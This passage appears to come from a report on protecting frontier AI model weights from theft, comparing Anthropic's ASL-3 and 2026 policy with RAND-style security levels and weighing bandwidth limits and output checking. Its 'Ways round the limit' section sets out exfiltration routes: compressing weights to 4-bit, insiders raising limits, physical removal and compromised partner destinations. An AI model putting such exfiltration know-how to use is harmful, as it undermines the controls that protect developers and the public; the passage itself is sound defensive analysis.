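| --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts of moderate effort |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading state-level institutions in most of their standard operations |
| SL5 | The same institutions in most of their top-priority operations |

The attackers that ASL-3 is meant to stop most closely match those in SL3, but ASL-3 excludes the insiders with the most access. It falls short of SL4 because it excludes governments that target Anthropic specifically. This comparison is based on what the standard is meant to stop, and the actual defences could be stronger or weaker.

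Anthropic's 2026 policy recommends security roughly equal to SL4 across the industry for models that could stand in for the rare experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons, and for models that could automate the work of large research teams. The company says it can't commit to these industry-wide recommendations on its own, because a developer that paused to meet them might fall behind less careful competitors. That may be true, but without that commitment the policy doesn't guarantee SL4 protection even for a model that the company believes needs it.

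Rinberg and colleagues present output checking mainly as a way to get from SL3 to SL4. They don't suggest it would be enough by itself.

### Ways round the limit

The calculations so far assume a 1-terabyte file, but many models are smaller. A 60-gigabyte model would take only 13 hours to copy at 10 megabits a second. A thief could also compress a large model before sending it. Converting 16-bit weights to 4-bit ones cuts the file to a quarter of its size, usually with some loss of quality, and shortens the copying time from nine days to a little over two. Compression helps less if the company already stores its weights at low precision. With output checks, at 0.5% of 100 gigabytes a day, even the compressed file would take 500 days to copy.

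An insider with authority over the network could raise the limit, just as an attacker with a powerful cloud account can remove a spending cap. Two-person approval is a better defence against this than a slow connection if it also covers changes to the limit, though it doesn't stop two people who work together.

Outbound limits don't prevent physical theft, because someone can carry a 1-terabyte drive out in a pocket. Rinberg and colleagues exclude physical theft from their analysis. Anthropic's trial of isolated working didn't focus on physical security either, but in October the company added goals for protecting its datacentres as it builds more of its own.

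A company also has to copy the weights to new servers, to backups and often to a partner's cloud, and those transfers need fast connections. Anthropic requires partners to have equivalent security controls. A company can also restrict fast transfers to a short list of destinations, but an attacker who controls one of those destinations can copy the weights at full speed.

Some valuable information is too small for a bandwidth limit to protect. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies the earlier framework to the techniques that companies use to build better models. An employee can pass on some of these techniques in a short conversation, and a competitor who learns them may be able to train a similar model without stealing any weights.

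### Evidence of real thefts

The two studies of output checking used simulations and calculated limits, so they don't show that anyone has stolen weights by hiding them in a model's answers. The intruders at NEAR AI and LiteLLM took data and credentials, and neither company reported losing a frontier model's weights. Unit 42 did obtain a complete set of weights on Google's Vertex AI, but in a security test that used a stolen credential rather than hiding the weights in answers.

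A company might not detect a theft, or might choose not to disclose one. In a policy framework published in June, Anthropic (2026) classed both the unauthorised removal of a covered model's weights and malicious changes to them as critical safety incidents.
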